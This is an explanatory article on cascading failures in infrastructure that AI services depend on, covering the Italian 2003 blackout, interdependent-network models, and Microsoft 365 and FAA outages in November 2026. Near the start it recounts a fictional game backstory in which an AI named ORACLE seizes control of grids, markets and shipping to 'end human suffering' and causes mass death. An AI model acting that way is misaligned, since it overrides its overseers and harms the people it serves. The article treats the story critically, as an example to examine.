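# Cascading failure in AI infrastructure: whether a three-day network collapse could kill billions, and how engineers limit the spread

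## The seventy-two-hour claim and the terms needed to test it

In a cascading failure, the loss of one part of a system causes the loss of others, step by step. Power engineers have long studied such failures, because an overloaded transmission line that switches off shifts its current onto neighbouring lines and can overload them in turn. The same pattern now concerns the people who run artificial intelligence (AI) services, because a chatbot depends on electricity, cooling equipment, telecommunications and cloud computing (computers rented over the internet). The operators of those systems are also beginning to use AI, so a fault that starts in one system may spread to the rest.

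The most extreme claim about such a fault is that a worldwide network collapse lasting seventy-two hours could kill billions of people.

### The story behind the numbers

The figures of seventy-two hours and 2.1 billion dead appear in *The Cascade*, a web page of fictional history for the science-fiction computer game CyberSprawl. The page describes how the game's world was ruined, and it gives no calculation for either figure.

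In the story, an AI named ORACLE has managed the world's supply chains, power grids and finance for thirty-five years. In April 2147, it becomes conscious and sets out to end human suffering. It reroutes shipping, freezes markets and redirects electricity between cities. Power grids fail in hour 38, food distribution in hour 42 and global communications in hour 45. ORACLE then breaks itself into fragments and goes silent.

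The collapse in CyberSprawl runs from 03:47 on 1 April to 03:47 on 3 April, which is forty-eight hours, not seventy-two. The story describes the 2.1 billion, about a quarter of its population, as dead in one passage and in another as minds that ORACLE copied onto the network and scattered there, "technically still present".

Most of the victims die in the weeks and months after ORACLE stops working, because nobody alive can still run power, water or food distribution by hand. People die of thirst in cities built on rivers because the water treatment plants have no manual mode. Even in the fiction, then, two billion people die from the long loss of service that follows the first three days.

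The seventy-two-hour claim can mean two different things. It can mean that services stop for seventy-two hours and then come back, in which case deaths depend on what households and hospitals have in store and on how quickly service returns. It can also mean that something happens over three days and leaves services down long afterwards. The length of the loss then matters far more than the seventy-two hours, and anyone who makes this claim has to explain why repair crews would fail for months nearly everywhere.

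Evidence for a temporary outage is not evidence for a lasting loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study that assigns no probabilities, argues that an initial failure, its spread, the failure of a safeguard and the loss of realistic means of recovery each need a separate explanation. It also warns against inferring that a loss is permanent because recovery did not happen within a limited period. For example, a city still without power on the fourth day may have it back by the tenth.

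### The layers of AI infrastructure

Judging how a fault might spread requires knowing what an AI service depends on. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, described AI as a five-layer cake. NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’* lists the layers as energy, chips and computing infrastructure, cloud data centres, AI models, and applications. This is a vendor's picture of what the world must build, and it is too coarse for tracing failures. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) is coarser still at the bottom, where it groups data centres, networks, cooling and power supply into a single infrastructure layer. Faults can pass between those parts, so it helps to divide the system into electricity, cooling, chips and data centres, the cloud control plane, networks, models, and applications and agents. Agents are AI programs that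 carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent on her phone to move a train booking to the next day. The phone sends the request by radio to a mast, and the telephone company's network carries it to the data centre where the application runs. The mast and all the other equipment along the route need power. The application checks who she is, adds its own instructions and forwards the request to the company that runs the model.

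*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes what happens next at Microsoft, where its authors work. A gateway receives the request. A load balancer, which shares out work among machines, checks which ones are healthy and have room, groups the request with others and passes it on. An inference engine, the program that runs the model, has already loaded the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) onto graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. It now computes the answer. The processors turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so they must slow down or stop soon after cooling fails.

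In this case, the model returns an instruction to look up trains. The agent contacts the railway's booking system, reads the reply and sends the model another request, which passes through all the same layers. In a ten-step task, a fault can interrupt the work at any of the ten steps.

The control plane is the part of a computing service that configures and directs the machines doing the work, but it never handles the traveller's words itself. At Microsoft it sets the traffic routes, the load-balancing rules and the way engineers deploy the engines. Just as a signal box can halt every train on a railway line, a wrong setting in the control plane can disable machines that have power and cooling and are not faulty.

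The physical layers also affect one another. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), single sites already draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, and their demand changes quickly and widely enough to cause problems for both the building's design and the grid's stability. Training a model creates heavy, sustained demand for power and cooling, while answering users' requests continues around the clock.

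Most failures in this stack stay small. Ranganathan and colleagues examined 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 and found that about 96 per cent affected a single endpoint, the address at which a service offers one model. They interpret this as evidence of effective containment. But the study included only incidents graded 2 and 2.5 on Microsoft's severity scale, which runs from 0, the most critical, to 4. Microsoft would probably grade an outage across many services at once as more severe, which would exclude it from the study.

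In about 74 per cent of the incidents in the same data, users received a general server error. Ranganathan and colleagues read this as evidence of gaps in the monitoring that is supposed to contain faults, because the system kept sending requests to engines that could no longer answer them.

The origin of the faults is less certain. Ranganathan and colleagues trace about 60 per cent of incidents to the inference engine and only 20 per cent to infrastructure, whereas *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), also based on Microsoft's records, names infrastructure as the primary cause. The difference may partly reflect how incidents are classified. Ranganathan and colleagues count exhausted resources as an engine fault and a shortage of computing capacity as an infrastructure fault, but the two are closely related in a crowded data centre.

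### How failures spread

Definitions of a cascade differ on whether it requires feedback. *Cascading Effect*, a glossary entry from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives an official German definition in which each event causes the next and all of them trace back to one initial event. For example, roadworks close one street, the diverted cars jam the next, and drivers avoiding that jam block a third. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter for engineers who keep large services running, defines a cascade more narrowly, as a failure that grows "as a result of positive feedback", so that each loss makes further losses more likely. A power cut that only stops a water pump meets the German definition but not Google's. The German definition suits a study of infrastructure better, because a short chain without feedback can still leave a town without water.

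In an example from Google, cluster A, a group of servers, handles 1,000 requests per second. Cluster B fails and its traffic moves to A, which now receives 1,200. Some of A's servers run short of memory or processing time and crash, so A completes far fewer than 1,000 requests per second. If there are other clusters, the load balancer shifts the excess to them and they may fail too, all within a couple of minutes.

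Such a failure can last longer than the fault that caused it. In another of Google's examples, a service runs well at 10,000 requests per second and starts to crash at 11,000. Cutting the traffic to 9,000 does not restore it, because by then only a few servers are up, and each one that restarts is overloaded and crashes again. If a tenth of the servers are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests per second before the service can recover. This is a self-sustaining overload, also called a metastable failure, in which retries and returning traffic keep the service overloaded after the original trigger has gone.

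In a common-mode failure, several parts fail together because they share a defect, supplier or condition, without one failure causing another. For example, a power cut stops two alarm clocks plugged into the same socket, though neither clock affects the other. Fraunhofer's *Common Cause Failure* gives larger examples, such as a hurricane that blocks roads and damages telephone and power lines.

AI services are exposed to this kind of failure because many of them depend on the same few suppliers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, estimates that three cloud companies provide roughly 60 per cent of the computing, storage and networking behind AI agents, and that three model developers hold 80 per cent of the market for models. A flaw in one developer's model could quickly reach every application built on it. The paper also gives two reasons why the danger may be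 smaller than those shares suggest. Developers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application makers keep a second supplier ready. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with British financial regulation, describes a harder problem. A bank can see its own suppliers but not how many other banks rely on them.

Two systems are interdependent when each needs the other to work. A filling station needs electricity to pump fuel, and the crew that repairs the power line needs fuel for its van. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, treat interdependence as a pair of one-way dependencies and advise analysts to study each direction separately. Their example of an electrical substation that powers a water utility's pumps is a one-way dependency. The dependency between a data centre and its grid is also mostly one-way. The data centre's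 swings in demand may disturb the grid, but the grid does not need the data centre until grid operators rely on computing done there.

Lewis and Petit sort these ties into four classes, taken from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly's *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001). Physical ties carry goods such as current or water. Cyber ties carry data, such as the readings sent to a grid control room over a telephone company's fibre. Logical ties run through decisions about money and staff. Geographic ties carry nothing and come from shared location. If a power cable and a fibre cable lie in the same trench, for example, one excavator can cut both. Geographic ties are therefore an exposure to common-mode failure, although they appear on the same map as the ties along which a cascade can spread.

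### Why simultaneous failure does not prove a cascade

If two rival chatbots rent machines in the same data centre and its cooling fails at nine one morning, both stop, but neither failure causes the other. If instead the first chatbot stops at nine, its users switch to the second, and the second fails under the extra traffic at twenty past, the failure is a cascade. A news report at ten would read the same in either case. As Sienicki and Sienicki write, "correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade."

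When two chatbots often fail on the same day, one may seem to be causing the other's failures even if it isn't. Suppose each chatbot fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. If half of each chatbot's failures instead come from a shared supplier, both fail together about once in 200 days, fifty times as often, although neither has ever caused the other to fail. Each is still down on one day in a hundred, so a company that looked only at its own record would notice no change. Sienicki and Sienicki make the more general point that the expected total of several losses is the sum of the expected individual losses whether or not they are independent, but dependence changes the chance that severe losses occur together.

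Two failures on the same date are evidence of a cascade only if the second system failed after the first, depended on it or took over its load, and would probably have kept running had the first survived. Investigators can establish the order of events from timestamps and traffic logs. The last condition is harder to establish because it concerns something that did not happen, so they often have to simulate it. In mixed cases, one failure only prolongs another that began independently, as when dead telephones slow the crew repairing a storm-damaged power line.

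By this test, the fictional catastrophe is only partly a cascade. The chain from lost power to failed water treatment to closed hospitals is a cascade, but the loss of ORACLE is a common-mode failure because it removes the same controller from every system at once. No single controller runs the real world's grids, waterworks and food supply, so a real event on that scale would need either some other component that nearly all of them share or connections strong enough to carry a fault from one to the next across continents.

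### What limits the damage

Which defence works depends on this distinction. Redundancy means having spare parts or routes that can replace those that fail, like the spare tyre in a car. It helps little against a common-mode failure if the spare came from the same faulty batch. Failover is the automatic transfer of work from a failed part to a working one, as when a hospital's generator starts during a power cut. It usually protects a service, but in Google's example it also lets the failure of cluster B bring down cluster A.

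Isolation means dividing a system so that a fault in one part cannot reach the others. When a faulty kettle trips the kitchen circuit, for example, the bedroom lights stay on. Load shedding means deliberately refusing some requests, or disconnecting some customers, to keep serving the rest, as a ferry crew does when it turns away late arrivals because the boat is full. Graceful degradation means giving up less important functions to keep the essential ones. A phone with a low battery, for example, dims its screen and stops background updates so that its owner can still make a call.

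Resilience engineering is the study and design of systems that keep working, adapt and recover under conditions their designers did not foresee. A hospital ward practises it when staff rehearse with paper charts, find out what goes wrong and change their routine, so that they can keep treating patients during an unexpected software failure. Lewis and Petit make a similar distinction between protection, which deals with known threats, and resilience, which is needed when protection is not enough. They do not consider a generator, a fuel store and a place in the refuelling queue enough preparation for a power cut. The organisations in a region also have to agree which services to restore first and where to send scarce supplies, because no site can decide that alone.

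## Italy 2003: how failures pass between a power grid and its communications

On 28 September 2003, mainland Italy and Sicily lost electricity, in some places for more than eighteen hours. Researchers often cite the blackout as a case in which failures in a power grid caused failures in its communications network, which in turn caused more failures in the grid. The official investigation supports only part of that account.

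### The line failures

The main record of the event is the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, the association of companies that ran continental Europe's high-voltage grids. At 3 a.m. on the day of the blackout, Italy was importing about 6,950 megawatts, a quarter of the electricity it was using, because foreign power was cheaper. About 3,500 megawatts of Italian demand came from pumps that push water uphill into reservoirs for power stations to use later.

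At 03:01 a heavily loaded power line in Switzerland, Mettlen–Lavorgo, sagged as the current heated it, and electricity arced to a tree. The line's protection system switched it off. Operators tried to reconnect it at 03:08, but a safety device blocked the attempt because the alternating voltages at the two ends were 42 degrees out of phase. The limit was 30 degrees, since a larger difference can damage nearby generators.

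The current moved to other lines. One of them, Sils–Soazza, now carried about 110 per cent of its rated load. It could do so for roughly fifteen minutes before it too sagged dangerously, but the operators did not know about that limit.

European grids follow the N-1 rule, under which the loss of any single component must not endanger the rest. UCTE concluded that the grid had met this rule before the first line failed, because the Italian controllers could have responded by stopping the pumps within about five minutes. ETRANS, the Swiss coordination centre, had a checklist that told its operator to ask them to do this. But the one operator on shift spent ten minutes coordinating the attempts to reconnect the line and other Swiss measures, then telephoned GRTN, the Italian grid operator, at 03:11 and asked it to cut imports by only 300 megawatts.

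GRTN had made the cut by 03:21, but it was too small and too late. At 03:25 Sils–Soazza also discharged into a tree and switched off. A third Swiss line switched off four seconds later, and Italy had separated from the European grid within about twelve seconds of the Sils–Soazza failure.

The telephone worked throughout, but the two companies disagree about what they said. ETRANS says it told GRTN which line had failed and which was overloaded, while GRTN says it heard only the request for 300 megawatts. Neither company gave the investigators a recording.

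The Swiss energy office, SFOE, blamed the slow Italian response and called the reasons in UCTE's interim report "merely the trigger". The Italian and French energy regulators, AEEG and CRE (2004), rejected the Swiss plan for a joint inquiry because the grid companies would have taken part in it. UCTE's committee also included those companies, although its independent experts had to agree on every conclusion. The order of events is more certain than who was to blame, because instruments in Germany registered a small jump in frequency as each Swiss line failed.

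### Two and a half minutes alone

Once separated, Italy was about 6,650 megawatts short. When demand exceeds generation, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz (cycles per second). Most Italian power stations would disconnect at 47.5 hertz to prevent damage, so automatic load shedding had to stop the fall before it reached that level. It disconnected about 3,200 megawatts of pumps and 7,700 megawatts of other demand, far more than the initial shortfall.

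This still wasn't enough, because Italy's own power stations were also shutting down. The voltage in northern Italy had collapsed during the separation, and 21 large thermal units stopped before the frequency reached 47.5 hertz. Smaller plants stopped too, and in total Italy lost about 7,500 megawatts of generation, more than it had lost in imports. The frequency reached 47.5 hertz two and a half minutes after the separation, and nearly all the remaining stations disconnected.

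Italy had survived a similar separation in May 1993. Lines tripped one after another and left most of the country 4,100 megawatts short, but load shedding steadied the frequency at about 48.8 hertz. UCTE attributes the different outcome in 2003 to the instability that accompanied the separation.

*The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) discusses faults in the operation of the load shedding, whereas UCTE judged that it worked properly, with about 85 per cent of 1,300 relays responding normally. UCTE accepts, however, that less demand was available to shed than the plan assumed. At night, much of the remaining consumption came from households and other customers whom the plan exempted.

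### When the communications failed

Up to this point, the official record contains no communications failure that disabled a power station. Plant owners gave UCTE their reasons for the loss of 62 large thermal units, and loss of communications is not among them. Relays reacting to low frequency stopped half of the units, and the other listed causes include turbine trips, boiler failures and overheated exhaust gases.

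The communications failed during the restart. GRTN's plan relied on 24 hydroelectric and gas-turbine units that could start without outside electricity (a black start), and on large thermal stations that could keep running by powering only their own equipment. This second method worked at eight of the 31 units where it was attempted, so the restart had fewer sources of power than its planners wanted.

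At 06:31, three hours after the collapse, the control room in Rome stopped receiving data from the grid around Florence and north of Rome because the telecommunications company's network that carried it had gone down. The three-hour delay would be consistent with equipment running out of battery power, but UCTE's description of the loss gives no reason for it. At 08:50 the control room also lost data from the areas around Naples and Palermo. It did not have complete data again until 13:17.

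Crews drove to the substations and operated the switches there, following telephone instructions from controllers. UCTE judged that the first loss of data had little effect on how long the restart took, but that the second made work in the centre and south harder to coordinate. Stuck switches, unstable voltages and falling reservoir levels also caused delays, so it is impossible to say how many of the eighteen hours were due to communications failures.

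The blackout contained a feedback loop in which the loss of power disabled communications, which made it harder to restore power. This loop made the blackout longer, whereas in the popular account it spread the blackout from one power station to the next.

*Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008) correctly states that communications failures impaired the grid's control system during restoration. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010), published in *Nature*, cites that paper as its source for the blackout but gives a different account. It states that power station shutdowns directly caused internet nodes to fail, and that the loss of those nodes made more power stations break down.

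Rosato and colleagues had not simulated failures passing back from communications to power either. They modelled the Italian high-voltage grid as 310 nodes and 361 connections, removed lines, and reduced the supply to what the remaining lines could carry. They then switched off every communications node whose nearest part of the grid had fallen below a set level of power. The communications network suffered proportionally more damage than the grid. That network was GARR, the internet backbone for Italian research institutions, not the network that controlled the grid.

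The maps of Italy in Buldyrev and colleagues' article are also illustrations. To make them, the researchers connected each internet server to the nearest power station, removed one station and used their own model to work out what would fail next. Later work presented the result as something that had happened. For example, *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (Parandehgheibi and Modiano, 2013) calls the blackout a real-world case of a small failure that cascaded between the two networks.

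### The two-network model

The model shows what would happen if two networks depended on each other completely, which makes it useful even though it does not describe what happened in Italy. It starts with equal numbers of power stations and communications servers. Each station is paired with one server, and neither can work without the other.

The calculation begins by removing some of the stations at random. This may split the surviving stations into several disconnected groups. Only the largest group counts as working, so every station outside it fails. The servers that depended on the failed stations also fail, which breaks the communications network into groups. Again only the largest group survives, and the stations that depended on the other servers fail. The process repeats until no more stations or servers fail.

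Suppose a station fails and its server stops. If that server was the only link between three southern servers and the rest of the network, all three count as failed, although they still have electricity. Their power stations then fail too, even though nothing was wrong with them or the lines around them.

Buldyrev and colleagues solved the model exactly for very large networks whose connections are random. Let k be the average number of connections per node and p the fraction of nodes that survive the first removal. When both networks have the same k, their equations reduce to one for P, the fraction of nodes still working at the end:

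P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

The term exp(−kP) is the probability that none of a node's connections leads to the working group, so 1 − exp(−kP) is the probability that at least one does. The formula squares this probability because the node needs such a connection in its own network and its partner needs one in the other network. In a single network, nodes have no partners, so the equation is P = p(1 − exp(−kP)).

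Both equations always have the solution P = 0, which means that nothing works. A single network has another solution as long as p is greater than 1/k. Two interdependent networks need p to be at least 2.4554/k. With an average of four connections per node, the single network breaks down when 75 per cent of its nodes are gone. The pair breaks down at about 39 per cent. The equations give these results for k = 4:

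| Nodes removed at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually towards nothing, whereas the pair still has about 31 per cent of its nodes working at the threshold and loses them all after a little more damage. An engineer who tested the pair by removing 20 per cent and then 38 per cent of its nodes would have little warning that removing 40 per cent would destroy the whole pair.

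Complete collapse also takes many rounds. If 40 per cent of the stations are lost at the start, 53 per cent are working after the first round, 43 per cent after the second and 39 per cent after the third. Losses then slow to one or two percentage points a round, leaving 30 per cent working after eight rounds. The decline then speeds up again, and by about the fifteenth round none are working.

Another unexpected result of the model is that hubs, the few nodes with very many connections, make paired networks more vulnerable to random failures. Hubs make a single network more resistant, because a random failure will probably hit a less important node. In paired networks, however, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it fails as soon as that node does.

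### What the assumptions leave out

The abrupt collapse depends on the rule that a power station stops as soon as it loses its server. Real stations and substations can often continue without a data connection. Under the Italian restart plan, staff could carry out the first steps on site without any communications.

The model also treats everything outside the largest connected group as failed. By that rule, Italy's grid would have failed in 1993 as soon as it separated from the rest of the European grid, which was larger, but it kept running. Even in 2003, a few small areas of the mainland with their own generation kept power.

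In other ways the model is too optimistic, because its connections carry no load. When the Mettlen–Lavorgo line failed, every part of the grid stayed connected, but the current moved to lines that could not carry it for long. A model that checks only whether nodes are connected cannot detect this danger.

In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues tested how much such simplifications matter. They first compared a simple model, in which failure spreads from node to node like an infection, with a model of how cascades develop in power systems. The grid was more vulnerable in the power-system model, so leaving out the physics of electricity can make a grid look safer than it is.

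Korkali and colleagues then compared a two-network model of the kind Buldyrev and colleagues used with three more realistic models of a power grid and its communications. The two-network model is safest with no coupling. In the other three, more coupling between power and communications generally made the grid less vulnerable. Korkali and colleagues argue that simpler models leave out the benefit of connecting systems that can do different things. For example, a control centre that can detect an overloaded line may be able to reduce the load before the line fails.

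The exception was an extreme case in which a communications failure immediately caused a grid failure, and more coupling could then do harm. Buldyrev and colleagues make the same assumption about every node, so the two studies are less contradictory than their titles suggest. They differ mainly in how a power station behaves when it loses its connection.

Events in Italy give some support to Korkali and colleagues, whose own evidence comes from simulations. In the twenty-four minutes between the first and second line failures, the Italian controllers needed to know more about the Swiss grid. After the blackout, ETRANS and GRTN added coupling to make the grid safer by arranging to exchange more live data, and UCTE recommended that other neighbouring operators do the same. But the two companies also installed direct telephone lines that did not rely on any other carrier, so they could still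 talk if the public network failed.

Backup power also matters because it adds a delay that the two-network model lacks. In *SPARC*, Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) examined this for Europe's internet exchanges, where separate networks pass traffic to one another. They mapped 552 buildings that house exchange equipment, along with the high-voltage substations that probably supply them. An industry standard requires such buildings to hold twelve hours of fuel. If they all do, and nobody refuels them, only a longer blackout will take them offline. The blackouts in Italy in 2003 and Spain in 2025 both lasted more than twelve hours.

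Shreedhar and colleagues also simulated how a grid failure would reach these buildings. Losing the most central 5 per cent of substations directly cut power to only 0.1 per cent of the exchange sites. Once the damage had split the grid into islands, between 9 and 52 per cent of the sites lost power. The range is wide because it depends on whether each island can balance its own supply and demand, as Italy did in 1993 but failed to do in 2003.

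Failover may not help much if the power cut covers a large area. Shreedhar and colleagues tested where traffic goes when a site disappears by withdrawing routes from a test network connected to the real internet. Most traffic moved to nearby sites, which in Europe often depend on the same grid. When they simulated the simultaneous loss of four metropolitan areas, between 7 and 40 per cent of the addresses they monitored in each area switched first to another of the four.

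These results concern the effect of a power failure on communications, which was also the better-documented direction in 2003. The reverse effect, of a communications failure on power, is more dangerous and depends on how grid operators design their controls. Operators might use an AI system in a distant data centre to adjust a substation. If the substation keeps its last safe setting when the connection fails, they lose some efficiency and some warning of trouble. If it shuts down instead, the design matches the only arrangement in which Korkali and colleagues found that more coupling can do harm.

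## Microsoft 365 and US air traffic control, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, millions of people lost access to their email for most of a day because network servers at Microsoft stopped responding. The next afternoon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped takeoffs nationwide because its network had become unreliable. Both failures began with changes that engineers had made to improve the system, and in both cases the equipment then received more connections than it could handle. The air traffic network seems to have stabilized after technicians blocked traffic from two sites, but Microsoft's servers kept failing for hours after engineers began to restart them.

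### The defect and the conditions that exposed it

Microsoft 365 is a set of office services that includes Outlook, Teams and Exchange Online, which stores and delivers email. About 430 million people use it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Many of their requests first reach a gateway, a large group of servers that accepts connections and passes each request to the right service.

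Microsoft published a preliminary report within days and replaced it with a final one on 20 November. According to the final report, as summarised in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), the outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day. It affected Exchange Online most.

The trouble started in July, when Microsoft began installing a defective fix on its gateway servers. The defect was in the Windows process that handles incoming connections. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* explains that it caused lock contention, which used up the servers' processing power and memory. A lock lets only one task at a time change a piece of shared data while the others wait, so adding more tasks only makes the queue longer.

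For the same reason, the defect was worse on newer machines, whose processors have more cores and can run more tasks at once. Microsoft did not catch it in load tests because it used older hardware with fewer cores, and traffic unlike that of 12 November, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without visible harm.

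Three other conditions then combined. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing fault in the eastern United States made Teams connections time out, and automatic failover moved their traffic to a gateway that also served Exchange Online. Microsoft was updating the gateway's software, which took nearly 14 per cent of its capacity out of service. North American demand reached its daily peak about fifteen hours after the failover.

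Microsoft's preliminary account described two of these conditions differently. It attributed the missing 14 per cent to an unrelated issue from the previous day, and it presented the Teams move as part of normal operations without mentioning the routing fault. The final version makes the outage look more like a product of routine work. Microsoft installs software and moves traffic away from faults all the time, and it maintains that the reduced capacity alone would not have caused an outage.

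### How an overload sustains itself

An invented example shows how two changes, each harmless alone, can overload a system together. A gateway has 100 servers running at 80 per cent of capacity, which is enough work to keep 80 servers fully busy. If 14 servers are out of service, the other 86 run at 93 per cent. If all 100 are available but traffic rises by 10 per cent, they run at 88 per cent. If both happen together, 86 servers have to do the work of 88, which is 102 per cent of their capacity.

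If one server now fails, the load balancer sends its users to the remaining 85, whose load rises to nearly 104 per cent. After ten failures, the load on the remaining 76 is 116 per cent, and each further failure makes the next more likely.

By this stage the overload sustains itself, as in Google's example, and removing the original causes no longer helps. Suppose only 20 servers are still running when traffic returns to normal and the 14 missing servers come back. Those 34 servers receive enough work for 80 and fail again. The operators can hold back most of the traffic, and they can also bring back many servers before they let users in.

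The Microsoft outage followed the same pattern, although the defect probably made servers fail at loads they could otherwise have carried. Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible for Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot and related platforms, described the process in a public post quoted in Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*. When a server stops responding, Microsoft's traffic management sends its users to other servers. This happens often and normally keeps customers from noticing a fault. On 12 November, the redirected users overloaded one server after another, and the failure spread through the whole group in less than two hours.

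At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive. Lamanna gave that figure without limiting it to a region, but El Cronista, working from the later report, applies it to North America, so it may not apply worldwide.

The outage was partly a common-mode failure and partly a cascade. All the servers with the July fix shared its defect, so sending users to a spare server only moved them to one with the same defect. But the servers had run with the defect for more than three months without stopping. They failed one after another because each took over work from those that had already failed, much as Swiss power lines did before the Italian blackout.

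Microsoft also divides its gateway into partitions to isolate failures, but Lamanna said a separate problem had prevented this from working. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) describes how traffic from the failing partitions therefore reached healthy servers around the world, turning a regional overload into a global one.

Retries can add to such an overload. A program that gets no answer will often repeat its request, which is sensible when a single server has failed. But suppose an email app calls a gateway, the gateway calls a mail service and the mail service calls a database. The app, the gateway and the mail service each try up to four times before giving up. If the database never answers, the mail service tries it four times for each request from the gateway, and the gateway sends four requests for each of the app's four attempts. One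 tap on the screen then causes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database.

The multiplication is much smaller while some attempts still succeed. If every attempt fails with the same probability q, independently of the others, the database receives an average of (1 − q⁶⁴)/(1 − q) requests per tap:

| Share of attempts that fail | Average requests to the database per tap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
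| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 47 |
| 100% | 64 |

A company that monitored its retries only on ordinary days would therefore see almost no extra load. Even when half of all attempts fail, retries only double the traffic. They add the most traffic when the service is almost completely down and can handle the least. A person who gets an error message and taps again starts another round of up to 64 attempts.

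### Twenty-four hours of recovery

Microsoft's engineers at first thought the problem was too much traffic. By 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, they had concluded instead that too many servers were unavailable and the remaining ones were struggling with the work.

The servers were also failing their automated health checks. Engineers used a different check to return some of them to service, and at about 23:00 UTC Microsoft announced that those servers were stable. Microsoft later added that they could stop responding again once they received traffic, according to The Tech Portal's *RESOLVED* (2026), published during the outage. The check could not show whether a server would keep working when users returned, because a server with no users looks healthy.

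Lamanna confirmed that waiting traffic had immediately overwhelmed the returning servers. That traffic probably included many retries, since email programs reconnect automatically. Microsoft's automated recovery also failed, because the company had not designed it to handle the loss of so many servers at once.

The defect's age delayed the repair further. Engineers can usually roll back a faulty new release quickly, but Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly reverse a change from July, so the engineers had to write an update that restored the old code. They then took each server out of service, restarted it from its failed state, applied the update, restarted it again and returned it to service. They did this in groups, while limiting the kinds of traffic that could reach the gateway. The update reached part of the capacity at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, fifteen hours after the outage began.

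Coordination was also difficult. Reuters reviewed internal memos in which Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice-president, described a "fog of war". According to IBTimes UK, which reported on the memos, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, and diagnostic data was scattered across several tracking systems. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could move off the failing gateway and recovered earlier than Exchange Online, which could not. If Teams had been down for as long as email, engineers would have had to repair the system without one of their main ways of communicating.

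Silver also reported Lamanna's remark that the failed component had gone through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", referring to its history and not to the July defect. The remark suggests that operators can get used to small failures when failover hides them, and then have little reason to find out what will happen when failover itself spreads the fault. Microsoft's repair plans, which include load shedding and smaller partitions, address that weakness.

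In Britain, the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, general practices and community health services. IBTimes Australia reported cancelled operations, staff working from paper records and disruption to urgent cancer referrals. Some British police forces had trouble with email and online reporting, and their national council told people with urgent concerns to telephone, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. The Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at about $7 billion.

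The outage also affected AI services. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer connectors that let their chatbots read a customer's Microsoft 365 data, and both connectors returned errors. The connectors had a one-way dependency on Microsoft's service, so they failed when it did, whether or not the AI models behind them were working.

The outage delayed mail, but Microsoft later found no permanently lost business messages. During the outage, it extended the time Exchange Online would keep trying to deliver a message from 24 to 48 hours. Retrying worked here because messages could wait in a queue until the servers were ready for them.

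### A flood in the air traffic network

Air traffic controllers speak to pilots by radio, but the transmitter may be hundreds of kilometres from the controller's desk. A telecommunications network carries voices and radar data between them. The contractor L3Harris operates this network for the FAA. It has been replacing the copper lines with optical fibre, and also replacing the old routers, which direct data through the network.

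FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes FAA head Bryan Bedford's fullest account of the failure, which he gave to a House of Representatives subcommittee on 1 December. On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, and suspended the work. He returned on 13 November and again had difficulty. He did not know that the main fibre line had a fault, which made the connection unstable and kept the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician then "forced it through", which set off a flood of signalling messages on a backup copper line.

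L3Harris attributes the failure to an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says a recent change from copper to fibre made worse. It has asked the manufacturer to modify the software. KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says* noted that the FAA had not independently confirmed this finding when L3Harris announced it.

Both explanations can be true, because a faulty line and a forced installation may have produced the conditions in which the incompatible routers flooded the network. But they differ on who was responsible. L3Harris receives roughly $1 billion from the FAA to maintain the network, so it has a reason to stress a flaw in someone else's product. The FAA's own analysis was still preliminary when Bedford testified.

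The FAA also has an interest in how people understand the failure, because the government is asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. The flood came from the modernisation work, although old equipment did fail under it and President Trump blamed an "ancient" system. L3Harris told lawmakers that it had installed 400 upgraded routers, of which only 69 were operating, and the FAA expects to convert more than 3,600. The network will therefore mix old and new equipment for some time, and an incompatibility between the two is most dangerous during that period.

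At the peak, the network received about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that the FAA identified two possible sources, the radio site in El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. A router that L3Harris had installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had also behaved abnormally.

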